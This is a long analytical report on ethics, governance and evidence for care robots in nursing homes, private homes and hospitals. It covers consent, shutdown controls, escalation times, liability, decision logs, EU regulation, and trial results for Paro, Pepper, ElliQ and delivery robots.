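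*A Tale of Two Capacities* notes that Canadian research guidelines count embarrassment as a sign of distress, along with anxiety, depression and acute stress. A robot is likely to miss a quiet sign like embarrassment, so it should leave at once when someone tells it to go, and staff should watch for distress that people don't voice.

A resident must be able to stop using the robot without losing her treatment. If she sends it away, a carer has to take over her reminders the same day. Staff should also ask what she wants done with the records it has already made.

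A person's capacity to consent can change after they have agreed. For long studies, Largent and colleagues recommend watching for signs of difficulty instead of scheduling regular tests. This works only if someone is watching, and after Hung's team left Paro behind at the end of their project, they found that staff had been leaving it with residents unsupervised. A home should therefore also set review dates, and bring them forward after an infection, a new medicine or several confused answers.

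A confused resident's replies should not retrain the robot either. Suppose Rosa, who chose her settings when she was well, becomes delirious and shouts at the robot every time it mentions tablets. A robot that adapts its value profile to complaints would give her health even less weight. It should instead stop adapting, report her refusals to staff and wait for a person to review her settings.

### Who can stop the robot

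The German Ethics Council recommends protective measures such as an emergency shutdown. Anyone in the room, including a visitor, should be able to stop the robot's movement. A robot that is lifting someone should stop by holding still or lowering them gently. The person cared for should also be able to end a conversation or send the robot out without needing a password.

Visitors should not be able to change the robot's rules. If anyone switches the robot off, it should send staff a message, because a resident who presses the stop button by accident also stops her insulin reminders. The home's system should also raise an alarm if the robot loses power or its connection.

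In some studies, stopping the robot is easy because people are always there. *Distributed agency in HRI* describes tests in a Danish care home in which a person controlled the robot remotely, staff and researchers could step in, and only residents started close contact. A home with two carers on duty at night cannot copy this arrangement, so it has to decide which matters the robot should refer to the carers and how quickly they need to respond.

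### What goes to a human, and how fast

A human should decide whenever a mistake could do serious harm, the robot's rules conflict, the person's capacity is in doubt, or the robot would have to tell somebody the person has not named. A human should also make any decision to override the person's refusal. The human has to respond before the delay does serious harm, so the deadline depends on the danger.

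The times below are illustrative. A clinician would have to set the real ones for each resident.

| What happens | A person responds within | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| A resident is on the floor and does not answer | 10 minutes | The robot keeps calling and rings the emergency services |
| A resident refuses insulin | 30 minutes | The robot tries the second contact, then the out-of-hours doctor |
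| A resident is crying and asks for someone | 15 minutes | The robot stays if she wants it to, and keeps calling |
| A reply about a routine tablet is unclear | The time of the next dose | The robot puts the tablet away and leaves a note |
| A son asks for his mother's records | Two working days | The robot shares nothing |

The robot should never treat silence as permission. If it asks a nurse whether it may tell the son, and the nurse is too busy to answer, it should not tell him. For dangerous events, the home has to decide in advance what the robot will do if nobody answers, because doing nothing would be unsafe.

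### A night-time alarm, minute by minute

Suppose the robot finds a resident, Edith, on the floor at two in the morning. It asks whether she wants help. She doesn't answer within 30 seconds, so it rings the carer on her floor, who has two minutes to accept the call and can reach the room in three. If the carer doesn't accept, the robot rings a colleague upstairs, who also has two minutes to accept but needs six to get there. If neither accepts, it calls an ambulance, which takes 15 minutes. Edith's doctor has said that someone must reach her within ten minutes.

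| Who comes | Ringing one phone at a time | Ringing both phones at once |
|---|---|---|
| The carer on her floor | 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| The colleague upstairs | 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 10.5 minutes | 0.5 + 2 + 6 = 8.5 minutes |
| The ambulance | 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 15 = 19.5 minutes | 0.5 + 2 + 15 = 17.5 minutes |

These are the longest times for each route. Ringing one phone at a time disturbs only one carer, but it breaks the ten-minute limit whenever the carer on Edith's floor is busy. Ringing both phones at once keeps to the limit unless both carers are lifting another resident, in which case Edith could wait 17.5 minutes. The home should settle this before the robot is in use, either by putting a third person on call in the building or by telling Edith and her doctor that it cannot promise ten minutes.

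A call counts as accepted only when a person confirms that they are coming, so voicemail doesn't count. The robot should also call again if nobody arrives on time, because a carer may accept and then be delayed by another emergency.

The moral rule applies if Edith answers that she wants to get up by herself. Suppose she has arranged for the robot to wait ten minutes and then ask again. If she is still on the floor and doesn't reply, it rings both phones. The colleague upstairs might not arrive until 19 minutes after the robot first spoke to Edith: up to 30 seconds for her first answer, ten minutes of waiting, and 8.5 minutes from the second question to the colleague's arrival. This delay may be fine for someone who often slides off the bed unhurt. It is riskier if she takes a blood thinner, which makes a blow to the head more dangerous, so she and her doctor should agree on the waiting time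 while she is well.

### Who answers when a rule does harm

The Andersons hold designers and builders responsible, while Andtfolk and Estman include caregivers and institutions. The German Ethics Council divides responsibility by level. Carers and the person cared for decide on everyday use, homes and manufacturers are responsible for what they provide, and politicians and insurers for the system around them. Homes must maintain and update their robots and keep checking that each person still has a reason to use one. The council adds that carers and institutions remain responsible even when no human can follow how a learning system works.

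In *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), the Austrian Bioethics Commission asked who is responsible for a robot's errors but left out civil and criminal liability because no widely accepted approach had yet emerged.

Sharing responsibility is fair, since several people usually contribute to a bad result. But it makes it easy for each of them to point to the others, and the German council warns of such an "erosion of responsibility". The best guide is who could have prevented the harm. If a resident misses her insulin and falls ill, the answer depends on the cause:

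| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The robot often mishears slurred speech, and the manufacturer knew | The manufacturer |
| Nobody had marked insulin as urgent | The clinician who approved the list, and the home if it never asked for one |
| The robot rang, but the home had cut the night shift | The home's managers |
| A carer accepted the call and forgot to go | The carer, unless the home had given her more calls than she could answer |
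| A relative turned off the calls because they were a nuisance | The relative, and the home for allowing it |

Without such a list, people tend to blame whoever was on duty, because that person was the last one who could have stepped in. It is fair to hold a carer responsible for an alarm only if she had the time, training and authority to respond to it. The resident should not have to work this out herself. The person the home has named as responsible for the rule should explain to her what happened and get the rule changed.

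The German Ethics Council suggests strict liability that manufacturers cannot exclude by contract, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. This would particularly help people with dementia, who may not remember what the robot did. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, also removes the need to prove fault. But victims generally still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers injuries, property damage and lost data, but not breaches of confidence, so a man whose robot told his daughter too much would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection.

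### What the decision log must record

A useful log lets someone who was not there reconstruct why the robot acted. A record containing only "nurse called, 02:00" is not enough to determine who was responsible. For Edith's fall, the log might contain the following.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What the robot detected | Person on floor, high confidence; no reply within 30 seconds |
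| What people had told it | Takes a blood thinner (entered by her nurse, 3 March) |
| The rule and settings in force | Fall rule, version 4; ten-minute wait agreed with Edith on 5 March |
| The software and model versions | Both version numbers, with the date of the last update |
| Other options, and why it rejected them | Waiting ten minutes: rejected because she did not reply |
| What it did | Rang both carers at 02:00:30 |
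| Who responded | Colleague upstairs accepted at 02:02 and arrived at 02:07 |
| Any override or change of rule | None |

If a robot runs on a language model, the log also needs to include the instructions and the words the model received, because the model's later explanation of why it acted can be plausible but have little to do with the real cause.

A log this detailed also contains private information about someone's refusals, falls and bad nights. The robot should store the few sentences that led to a decision rather than a continuous recording of the room. The person cared for, or their representative, should be able to read the log, and the home should set a date for deleting it.

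### Law and standards

The EU's AI Act will require some of this, but later than planned. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, sets fixed delays for high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery.

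The rules for machinery are less certain. Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament pushed to take regulated products out of the Act, arguing that other laws already covered them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the May deal exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A wiki is weak evidence, so a manufacturer of lifting robots should check the amended regulation itself.

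Many care robots may never count as high-risk. AI in a regulated product generally counts only if an outside body has to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A simple companion robot may not meet this definition, although one that reads emotions from people's faces may come under a separate heading. Even high-risk systems need not comply if they were sold before the new dates, unless someone significantly modifies them, as Joana Soares pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026), written before the final text. Those intended for public authorities have until the end of 2030. A private home that buys a robot in early 2028 might therefore never get the legal protections.

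The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. A resident who forgets this will need reminding, even if the law turns out not to require it.

Whether a robot is a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer says it is for. A robot sold to monitor a disease probably is one, while a robot sold for company usually isn't. The classification can affect who checks a trial. For *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues (2022) asked a Danish research ethics committee for approval and learned they did not need it, partly because Lovot was not a medical device. They still followed international research ethics.

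| Law or standard | Status | What it mainly demands | Does it cover moral rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Risk management, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | Only at the edges: it bans AI that exploits age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safe machines; for self-learning ones, a year's records of safety decisions | No |
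| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applied since May 2021 | Safety, performance and clinical evidence | No |
| ISO 13482, for personal care robots | First edition 2014; a revision extends it to service robots | Protection from physical hazards such as collisions and falls | No |
| BS 8611, a British guide | Second edition 2023; voluntary | A search for ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy | Yes, as advice to designers |
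| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Risk plans, explanations, human supervision and records for "high-impact" AI, including some medical devices | No |

BS 8611 comes closest to the concerns of a person who refuses a tablet. Designers using it look for ethical hazards, much as engineers look for sharp edges, and reduce the risk from each. But it is only guidance, so a manufacturer can't use it to prove that a robot's rules are good. An ISO 13482 certificate, which is narrower, can help show that a robot is unlikely to crush someone's hand, but not whether it should ring her son. Buyers should ask which edition of ISO 13482 the manufacturer tested against.

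None of these laws and standards specifies how many times a robot may ask, or whom it may tell. A home that wants an adequate log, a working override and notice of every change to the rules should require all three in the purchase contract.

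## What use in nursing homes and private homes has shown

Even with a good contract and a full log, a home needs to know whether the robot is likely to help its residents. Many Japanese nursing homes have bought robots, and researchers have run at least 20 randomised trials of robots for people with dementia. Nearly all of this research compares care with a robot to care without one, so it is little help in deciding whether the robot should have moral rules.

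### Japanese nursing homes

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. The sample was 265 homes that answered both times, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. The robots were lifting aids, devices that help residents move about or bathe, and monitors such as bed sensors that alert staff when someone gets up. Homes with more robots had fewer staff leaving, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers (wounds from lying in one position for too long).

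In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three researchers report that the average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and that doubling that number was associated with about 3% more care staff, or roughly 1.2 extra people. They also found that homes with more mobility robots had more falls. The only figures available on residents' health are second-hand. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think tank's summary, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls. It does not explain how many robots a home needed to achieve this, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

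The funders that the University of Notre Dame lists are institutes at Stanford and Notre Dame and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder. The list includes no robot makers.

The robots may not have caused these results, because homes choose whether to buy robots and those that do differ from the rest. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared the two groups among 857 Japanese homes in 2017, when about a quarter had a robot. The buyers were larger, owned more equipment of other kinds, and were more likely to have a personnel manager and to be trying to raise wages. Such homes may also be better at turning residents in bed every few hours, which would reduce ulcers with or without robots. Surveying the same homes twice helps to account for lasting differences between them, but not for other changes made when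 the robots arrive, as when a new manager buys sensors and retrains the staff in the same month.

Staff numbers could also explain part of the link between robots and fewer ulcers. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* analysed more than 1,000 Japanese homes and found that those with more staff per resident reported fewer ulcers, but it found no such link for restraints. Staffing is therefore a less likely explanation for the lower use of restraints. A monitor might reduce their use because a night carer who is warned that a resident is getting up has less reason to strap her in. Most people would probably accept surveillance in place of a restraint, but Lee and colleagues' results do not show whether residents felt watched.

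### What a subsidy can show about cause and effect

Eggleston and colleagues used differences in government subsidies to better estimate how robots affect staffing. Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, planned to subsidise from zero to about 1.2 robots per nursing home in 2017. A subsidy typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Homes in generous prefectures were therefore more likely to buy robots, for a reason unrelated to how the homes were managed. If these homes had more staff than similar homes elsewhere, the robots are the likely reason, as long as the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots. Economists call a subsidy used in this way an instrumental variable.

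By this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, and managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the increase was in temporary and part-time staff. The survey did not record working hours, so in some homes two part-time carers may have replaced one full-time carer.

An effect this large is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% means about 12 more people, often in homes that had bought only monitoring equipment. In a plain comparison, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff than homes without them. The researchers' own centre at Stanford writes in *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* that they could "confidently isolate" the causal effects, but in the paper the researchers claim only to suggest them.

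The subsidy study measured staffing and revenue, but not ulcers or restraints. There is therefore some causal evidence that robots help homes keep staff, but only a correlation between robots and better care for residents.

Both studies count the robots a home has, not how much anyone uses them. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a report that about half of the Japanese facilities with such equipment do not seem to use it effectively. If so, the benefits in homes that use their robots well could be larger than the studies' averages, though those homes might have improved without the robots.

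### Paro and the soft toy

Researchers have tested the robot seal Paro more than any other companion robot. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a review of robot pets in care homes, includes a trial in 28 Australian homes. Wendy Moyle and her colleagues randomly assigned each home to use Paro, use a soft toy that looked like Paro, or provide usual care. Residents with dementia spent 15 minutes with the robot or the toy on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, and no carer led the sessions.

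This trial compared Paro with a soft toy and with usual care, which separates the effect of the robot's behaviour from the effect of having something furry to hold. Among the 415 residents, Paro was better than the toy at getting people to look and talk. Video recordings showed less agitation with Paro than with usual care, but a standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the three groups. A home that mainly wants to comfort people could reasonably try the toy first. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, a public body, paid for the trial.

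It is not clear who benefits most from Paro. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes a ten-week study in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended restricting Paro to people with low to moderate agitation. But a trial by Jøranson and colleagues found that it improved quality of life only among residents with severe dementia. The two studies measured different things, and subgroup results are often not replicated in later trials. It makes more sense to offer Paro to a resident and watch how she responds than to choose by diagnosis.

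*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) tested whether Paro works when staff do very little. Its 85 participants lived in six Japanese group homes, which are small shared homes for people with dementia. The researchers randomly assigned each home to have Paro either once or three times a week for a month. Sessions lasted an hour, and Paro sat on a table in a communal area, according to an earlier summary by Inoue, Kono and colleagues, *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (2025).

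The carers' burden score fell by 3.29 points in the homes with three sessions a week (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Residents' symptoms improved by 1.98 points, but the interval ranged from an improvement of 4.10 to a worsening of 0.15, so the result may be due to chance. The researchers attribute the uncertainty to the small sample. A bigger problem is that every home had Paro, so the trial can show only whether more use is better than less. Takanori Shibata, who invented Paro, co-wrote the earlier summary, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

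### Pooling the trials

Most trials of companion robots are small, so reviewers combine them by converting each result into standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* pools 20 randomised trials and finds an overall effect of 0.286 standard deviations. The average person with a robot therefore did better than about 61% of the people without one, where 50% would mean no effect.

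An overall figure like this combines very different outcomes. The first six rows of the table come from Ong and colleagues' pooled review of 14 studies, reported in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025). The last row comes from *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) and covers five trials with 472 people. A negative number means an improvement for agitation, anxiety and depression.

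| Outcome | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | −0.38 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| Social interaction | 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.97 |
| Positive mood | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.64 |
| Anxiety | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.46 |
| Depression | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.49 |
| Quality of life | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.46 |
| Quality of life (2026 review) | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |

Robots seem to cheer people up and get them talking, but there is no good evidence that they relieve depression or improve quality of life. Even the result for agitation is uncertain. The 2026 review found no significant effect, which may be partly because its method gives wider intervals when there are few trials.

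The 2026 review also estimates that, in a new setting, the true effect on quality of life could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.86, a large loss, to 1.16, a large gain. In a trial by Valentí-Soler and colleagues, people at a day-care centre did have a worse quality of life with Paro than the comparison group had without it. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* (2026) counts seven studies of robots and quality of life in dementia, of which only two found a significant improvement. A home should therefore expect only some residents to enjoy a companion robot, and should stop using it with those who do not.

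### Sharing a robot, and being left alone with it

Hung's team did qualitative studies of Paro and Lovot in Canadian care homes, so they did not measure how large the robots' benefits were. The studies are better evidence of how homes share the robots among residents. For example, staff did not think to invite Mrs Zhang.

Access to a robot can be unequal even when every resident is invited to use it. In *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, care staff describe residents who will not share. One woman would not let anybody else have the robot cat, so the home was trying to get more cats. A rule that the robot must divide its time fairly would not help much, because somebody would still have to take the cat off her lap. Staff could record who has had the robot and ask why some residents never have.

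Leaving residents alone with Paro, as staff did after Hung's project ended, is not always harmful. Nobody led the sessions in the Australian trial either, and in the Japanese group homes the aim was to free staff for other work. But researchers had planned those sessions and were measuring how residents responded. In an ordinary home, a resident who becomes worried about the robot may stay worried until someone happens to come past. It would be sensible for a carer to look in after a few minutes, and to stay with any resident whose reaction to the robot is still unknown.

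There is much less evidence on Lovot than on Paro. The Austrian magazine trend reports that a Danish consultancy, Public Intelligence, has been testing 22 Lovots for local councils in Danish and Swedish care services since August 2025. The consultancy's founder says staff tell him on every visit that they will not give theirs back. One young woman sits on the floor and counts to 400 until her Lovot "falls asleep", which calms her for about 15 minutes. A man who finds mornings hard gets up because the robot is waiting for him.

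These stories are believable, but they come from the people running the test, and there is no comparison group. Another woman in the article says Lovot makes her feel that somebody needs her. That same feeling upset some people with the meowing robot cat in Wang and colleagues' review. The same behaviour can comfort one person and distress another, and a carer who knows them is more likely than the robot to notice the difference.

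### Pepper and other humanoid robots

The CARESSES project, funded by the European Union and the Japanese government, tested whether the humanoid robot Pepper works better if it adapts to a person's culture. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the trial in care homes in England and Japan. Some residents had a fully adapted Pepper for up to 18 hours over two weeks, some had a more limited version, and the rest had their usual care. Only 33 people completed the trial.

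The 2026 pooled review gives the trial an effect of 1.14 on a measure of emotional well-being, which would be very large. The confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 2.04, so the real benefit could be modest. Because this figure compares the adapted robot with usual care, it is evidence that a visit from Pepper helped, but not that the cultural adaptation did.

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) gives a better picture of what it is like to live and work with such robots. It reviews 18 studies of 12 kinds of humanoid robot in residential care, looking for Tronto's four qualities of good care. It includes only studies with accounts from both residents and staff, which makes it a good source for what can happen, but it can't show how often.

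The robots filled some gaps. One man liked a robot that greeted him by name every day, because nobody else at the centre did. Carers who disliked leading exercises in front of a group were glad to let a robot do it, and others with little experience of organising activities could offer more of them with Pepper. A robot that watched over residents at night made carers less tired. In many of the studies, residents and staff were in a better mood when the robot was there.

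But the robots also made more work for carers. Those using the small humanoid Zora had to type what it should say while the resident waited for an answer. A group session needed two carers, one for the robot and one for the residents, in homes that often had only one to spare. In another study, during the pandemic, staff had to haul the heavy robot Pepper from room to room because it could not get over doorsteps. Some carers compared their robot to another patient with dementia who needed constant care. Others asked why their employer was buying robots instead of raising wages.

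Problems like these don't always go away with practice. Huisman and Kort (2019), in *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes*, followed Zora in 14 care organisations, where staff reported obstacles such as the time it took to start. According to Yuan and colleagues, the researchers fixed some faults, including the short battery life and weak Wi-Fi connection, and gave staff a tool for writing their own programs.

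The robots could also make good carers worse at their jobs. On walks with residents with dementia, carers normally choose a route to suit how people are that day and keep adjusting the pace. When a robot joined one such group, everyone had to follow its fixed route at a fixed speed and stay indoors. In another study, carers who used to invent activities for the residents they knew had to run the standard ones stored in the robot Pepper. Where carers could design their own games for it, residents liked these better than the researchers' games.

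The studies appeared between 2006 and 2022, so a robot with a current language model would probably understand residents better than most of the robots studied did. Someone might still have to move it, charge it or sit with a resident who finds it confusing.

### ElliQ and other robots in private homes

There is less evidence from private homes, partly because trials are harder to run in a hundred homes than in a few nursing homes. Governments are paying for companion robots anyway. WORLD's *A robot for grandma* reports that Washington State announced in March 2026 that it would cover the cost of ElliQ for eligible people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state's decision to pay for ElliQ is not evidence that it works.

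The best-known figure for ElliQ is a 95% reduction in loneliness, which New York State's Office for the Aging and the maker, Intuition Robotics, published in 2023. It relies on users' own reports and has no comparison group. People who accept a talking device may be more inclined than others to feel less lonely, and some may have received it at a low point and would have improved anyway. Both organisations also had an interest in a favourable result, since the company sells the device and the agency had chosen to distribute it. No independent randomised trial of ElliQ appears to have reported results.

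A public programme could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. If more people apply than there are devices, the state could choose by lottery who gets one first and ask everyone about loneliness after six months. The people still waiting would be the comparison group.

The other evidence from private homes comes from small projects. Akinrintoyo and Salomons tested their therapy robot with nine people, and the robot that prompts Brian Marquis serves one household. ICT&health, a Dutch health-technology publication, describes a study by the University of Nottingham with the charity Age UK Bristol. Two or three times a week for six weeks, volunteers visited older people remotely through a robot that they steered around the home, and led them through an exercise programme. The participants became slightly less frail and more confident about going out. They also had regular company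 and a fitness plan, so the robot itself may have contributed little to these improvements.

### Whether any of these robots applied a moral rule

For each of these robots, the table separates what the machine does by itself from the moral choices that people make about it.

| Robot | What it does by itself | Who makes the moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors in Japanese homes | Alert staff when someone leaves the bed or falls | The maker decides what triggers an alert, and the home decides whom to monitor |
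| Paro | Reacts to touch, sounds and its name | Staff decide who has it, and when to take it away |
| Lovot | Approaches people and remembers their faces | Staff, as with Paro |
| Pepper in the CARESSES trial | Adapts its conversation to the person's culture | The designers, who chose what it should adapt |
| Humanoid robots in Yuan and colleagues' review | Run stored programs, or say what somebody types | Designers and staff |
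| ElliQ | Starts conversations, gives reminders and remembers what people tell it | The maker, though the user can mute it |

None of the published accounts describes a robot that weighed one value against another when choosing what to do. Paro has a simple model of its own emotions, as *Increasing efficiency and well-being* explains, so it can act happy, angry or sleepy, but this involves no judgement about what the resident wants or needs. Pepper in the CARESSES trial came closest, because learning about a person's customs is a little like building a value profile. But finding a suitable topic of conversation is much easier than deciding whether to tell a nurse about a refused tablet.

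ElliQ is the hardest to classify because it decides when to speak, and its maker, Intuition Robotics, may have written instructions about when to leave people in peace. A programmer can write a moral rule, so ElliQ could have one even if, as WORLD's article says, the care robots now on sale can perform only the tasks they have been programmed for. Finding out would require asking the company for the instructions.

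### What went wrong, and whether a rule would have helped

The episodes below happened to real people. The first six come from Yuan and colleagues' review, the next from Wang and colleagues', and the last from trend's article. The right-hand column gives a judgement about each case that nobody has tested.

| What happened | Would a moral rule have made a difference? |
|---|---|
| A resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong doses, and its answer brushed his worry aside | Yes, if the robot had recognised the worry and had a rule to offer him someone to talk to |
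| A robot's songs brought back traumatic memories, and it went on playing sad music | Only if it could detect distress. A carer in the room could have turned it off |
| A robot's flashing eyes frightened residents at night and disturbed their sleep | No. The lights needed to be off |
| A resident became frustrated because she could not finish the exercises that a robot demonstrated | Perhaps, if the robot had stopped to offer easier ones |
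| Residents blamed themselves when a robot misunderstood them | Hardly. A designer can have the robot say that the mistake was its own |
| A man had to drop out because he could not hear the robot, even with his hearing aid | No. It needed a better speaker or subtitles |
| People became distressed when they could not work out what a robot cat wanted | Perhaps, but it is simpler for staff to take the cat away |
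| A Vienna care home used Paro successfully, then put it in storage when the project ended | No. The home needed trained staff and a budget |

Good design or an attentive carer would have dealt with most of these problems. A moral rule might have helped in a few cases, but only if the robot could tell that someone was upset, which these robots could not do reliably.

The man's worry about the doses is the most serious case because he may have been right. A robot told to "report any concern about medicine to the nurse" might have reported his complaint to the nurse he was complaining about. A better rule would have the robot ask him whom he would like to tell.

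None of the episodes was clearly caused by a moral rule, as we would expect if none of the robots had one. The field reports also contain little about unwanted reminders or breaches of privacy, which are central to the debate over moral rules, most likely because most of the robots sang, led exercises or sat on people's laps. Few had anything to do with medicines, so few could have reported that a resident had refused them. The lack of complaints is therefore no reason to think that residents would accept a robot that reports refusals.

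Mobility robots could be an exception to the pattern, because their use has been linked to falls in Japan. The researchers suggest that vulnerable residents may have problems when they use new devices to move about more. A rule to encourage independence could make this worse if the robot urged people to walk when they were tired. Safety features such as a steadier frame would probably help more than a rule, and staff can help by checking who is fit to use the device on a given day.

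### The missing comparison

No field trial appears to have compared a care robot that applies moral rules with the same robot without them. The trials of Paro and Pepper show that such a comparison is possible. Moyle's team compared Paro with a look-alike that did nothing, and the CARESSES team tested two versions of Pepper with residents. A trial of a moral rule could give every resident the same reminder robot and randomly assign whether it applies the rule or reports every refusal to staff.

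A trial of the rule would have to be fairly large. Suppose that without the rule, 10% of refusals lead to a harmful missed treatment, and that the rule halves this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 refusals in each group, or 860 in total. A home with 40 refusals a week would reach that total in about five months.

A few residents usually account for many of the refusals, and one person's refusals tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of refusals by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of refusals per resident and *r* is how similar one resident's outcomes are. If *m* is 20 and *r* is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, and the trial needs about 4,100 refusals. This would take two years in one home, or about four months in six homes of the same size. The researchers would also have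 to ask residents about privacy and check for hidden tablets, since a rule could reduce missed treatments and still make residents' lives worse.

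## What use in hospitals has shown

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a hospital where a robot called TUG delivered linen and medicines. TUG is a box on wheels that finds its own way along corridors and into lifts, then announces its arrival. The staff disagreed sharply about it. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog's account of the research, quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called TUG "my buddy". Staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying.

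The main difference between the wards was the work. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* reports that the post-natal ward had fewer critical situations, its staff had fewer tasks to manage at once, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. He did not also have to move patients, which suggests that on the cancer ward the person meant to load the robot was often busy elsewhere. TUG could not adjust to these conditions because it followed a programmed task, needed a person at each end, and announced itself without being able to detect whether it was a good time.

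Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe count TUG as a care robot. By their test, delivery suits a robot well because the goal is to get something to the right place. But a delivery also takes up the recipient's time, and on a cancer ward the recipient may be with a very ill patient.

### How much time the robots save

Reports on current robots often count deliveries. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a review, reports that the delivery robot Moxi had made more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals by 2025. Another review, *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, gives figures of over 500,000 deliveries and over 30 hospitals. Neither total measures time saved, and the first review warns that much of the evidence comes from pilots or from companies selling the robots.

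Distance travelled is also a weak measure of benefit. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023) reports that one hospital's six TUG robots covered 5,500 miles in a year, or about 2.5 miles a day each. This helps staff only if they would otherwise have walked those miles, and if loading the robots and freeing them when they get stuck takes less time than the walking would have.

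The best recent figures in favour of delivery robots come from a hospital pharmacy in Qingdao, China, that prepares about 3,500 bags of intravenous medicine a day. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three months before and after the pharmacy introduced robots. The time to deliver the same number of bags fell from 103 minutes to 70. The same seven couriers covered 40 wards instead of 20, and the robots had no incidents.

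However, the pharmacy also automated its labelling and upgraded its packing system, so the robots may not account for all of the improvement. The paper also gives two figures for the reduced rate of delivery errors, 0.0073% in its abstract and 0.073% in its table. At 3,500 bags a day, the first would mean about one error every four days and the second two or three errors every day.

A ward in Munich had less success. Warmbein and Sehn (2025) tested a robot called JEEVES, originally a moving hotel minibar, with a phone app that patients used to ask for things. Over seven months, the researchers found no direct effect on how far nurses walked, how stressed they felt or how much radiation they received. The patients were having radioactive treatments, so fewer visits to their rooms might have reduced the nurses' exposure. Nurses' ratings of how often they felt interrupted stayed low, between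 2 and 6 on a 20-point scale.

The robot may have had too little to do. Patients made 657 requests through the app in six months, and three quarters of these, about three a day, were for service items such as drinks. A single nurse made around 60 trips per shift, so even if the robot had handled every service request, it could hardly have reduced the nurses' workload. The ward was also an easy one for a robot, with planned treatments, stable patients and few emergencies. The manufacturer's operators were on hand as well.

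These results make larger promises about robots look doubtful. In *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate that robots could replace 62% of nurses' direct work with patients. They added up the time nurses in six Chinese hospitals spent in 2016 on tasks for which a robot had been designed, but only 15.6% of those robots were in use. The two largest tasks were ward rounds and psychosocial support. The estimate includes all the time nurses spent on these tasks, even if a robot can do only part of the work, such as part of a ward round.

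Unreliable robots can add work for staff. Of the 40 studies reviewed in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, ten reported that the robots had less effect than staff had expected, and several reported more work and more errors. One employee who had given up on the robots said, "If I want something done, I will do it myself."

### Patients' reactions

Florence, a humanoid robot in Singapore, dealt with patients directly. It found them by face recognition, measured their temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and brought them medicines and snacks. *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 67 patients on a general ward, 53 of whom completed a survey afterwards.

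Eighty percent of patients had a positive experience with the robot, Florence. 95% found it friendly and polite, and nine in ten were interested in having it continue to care for them. Only half trusted it to work without a nurse. Half also reported long waits, because it got lost or failed to detect their faces.

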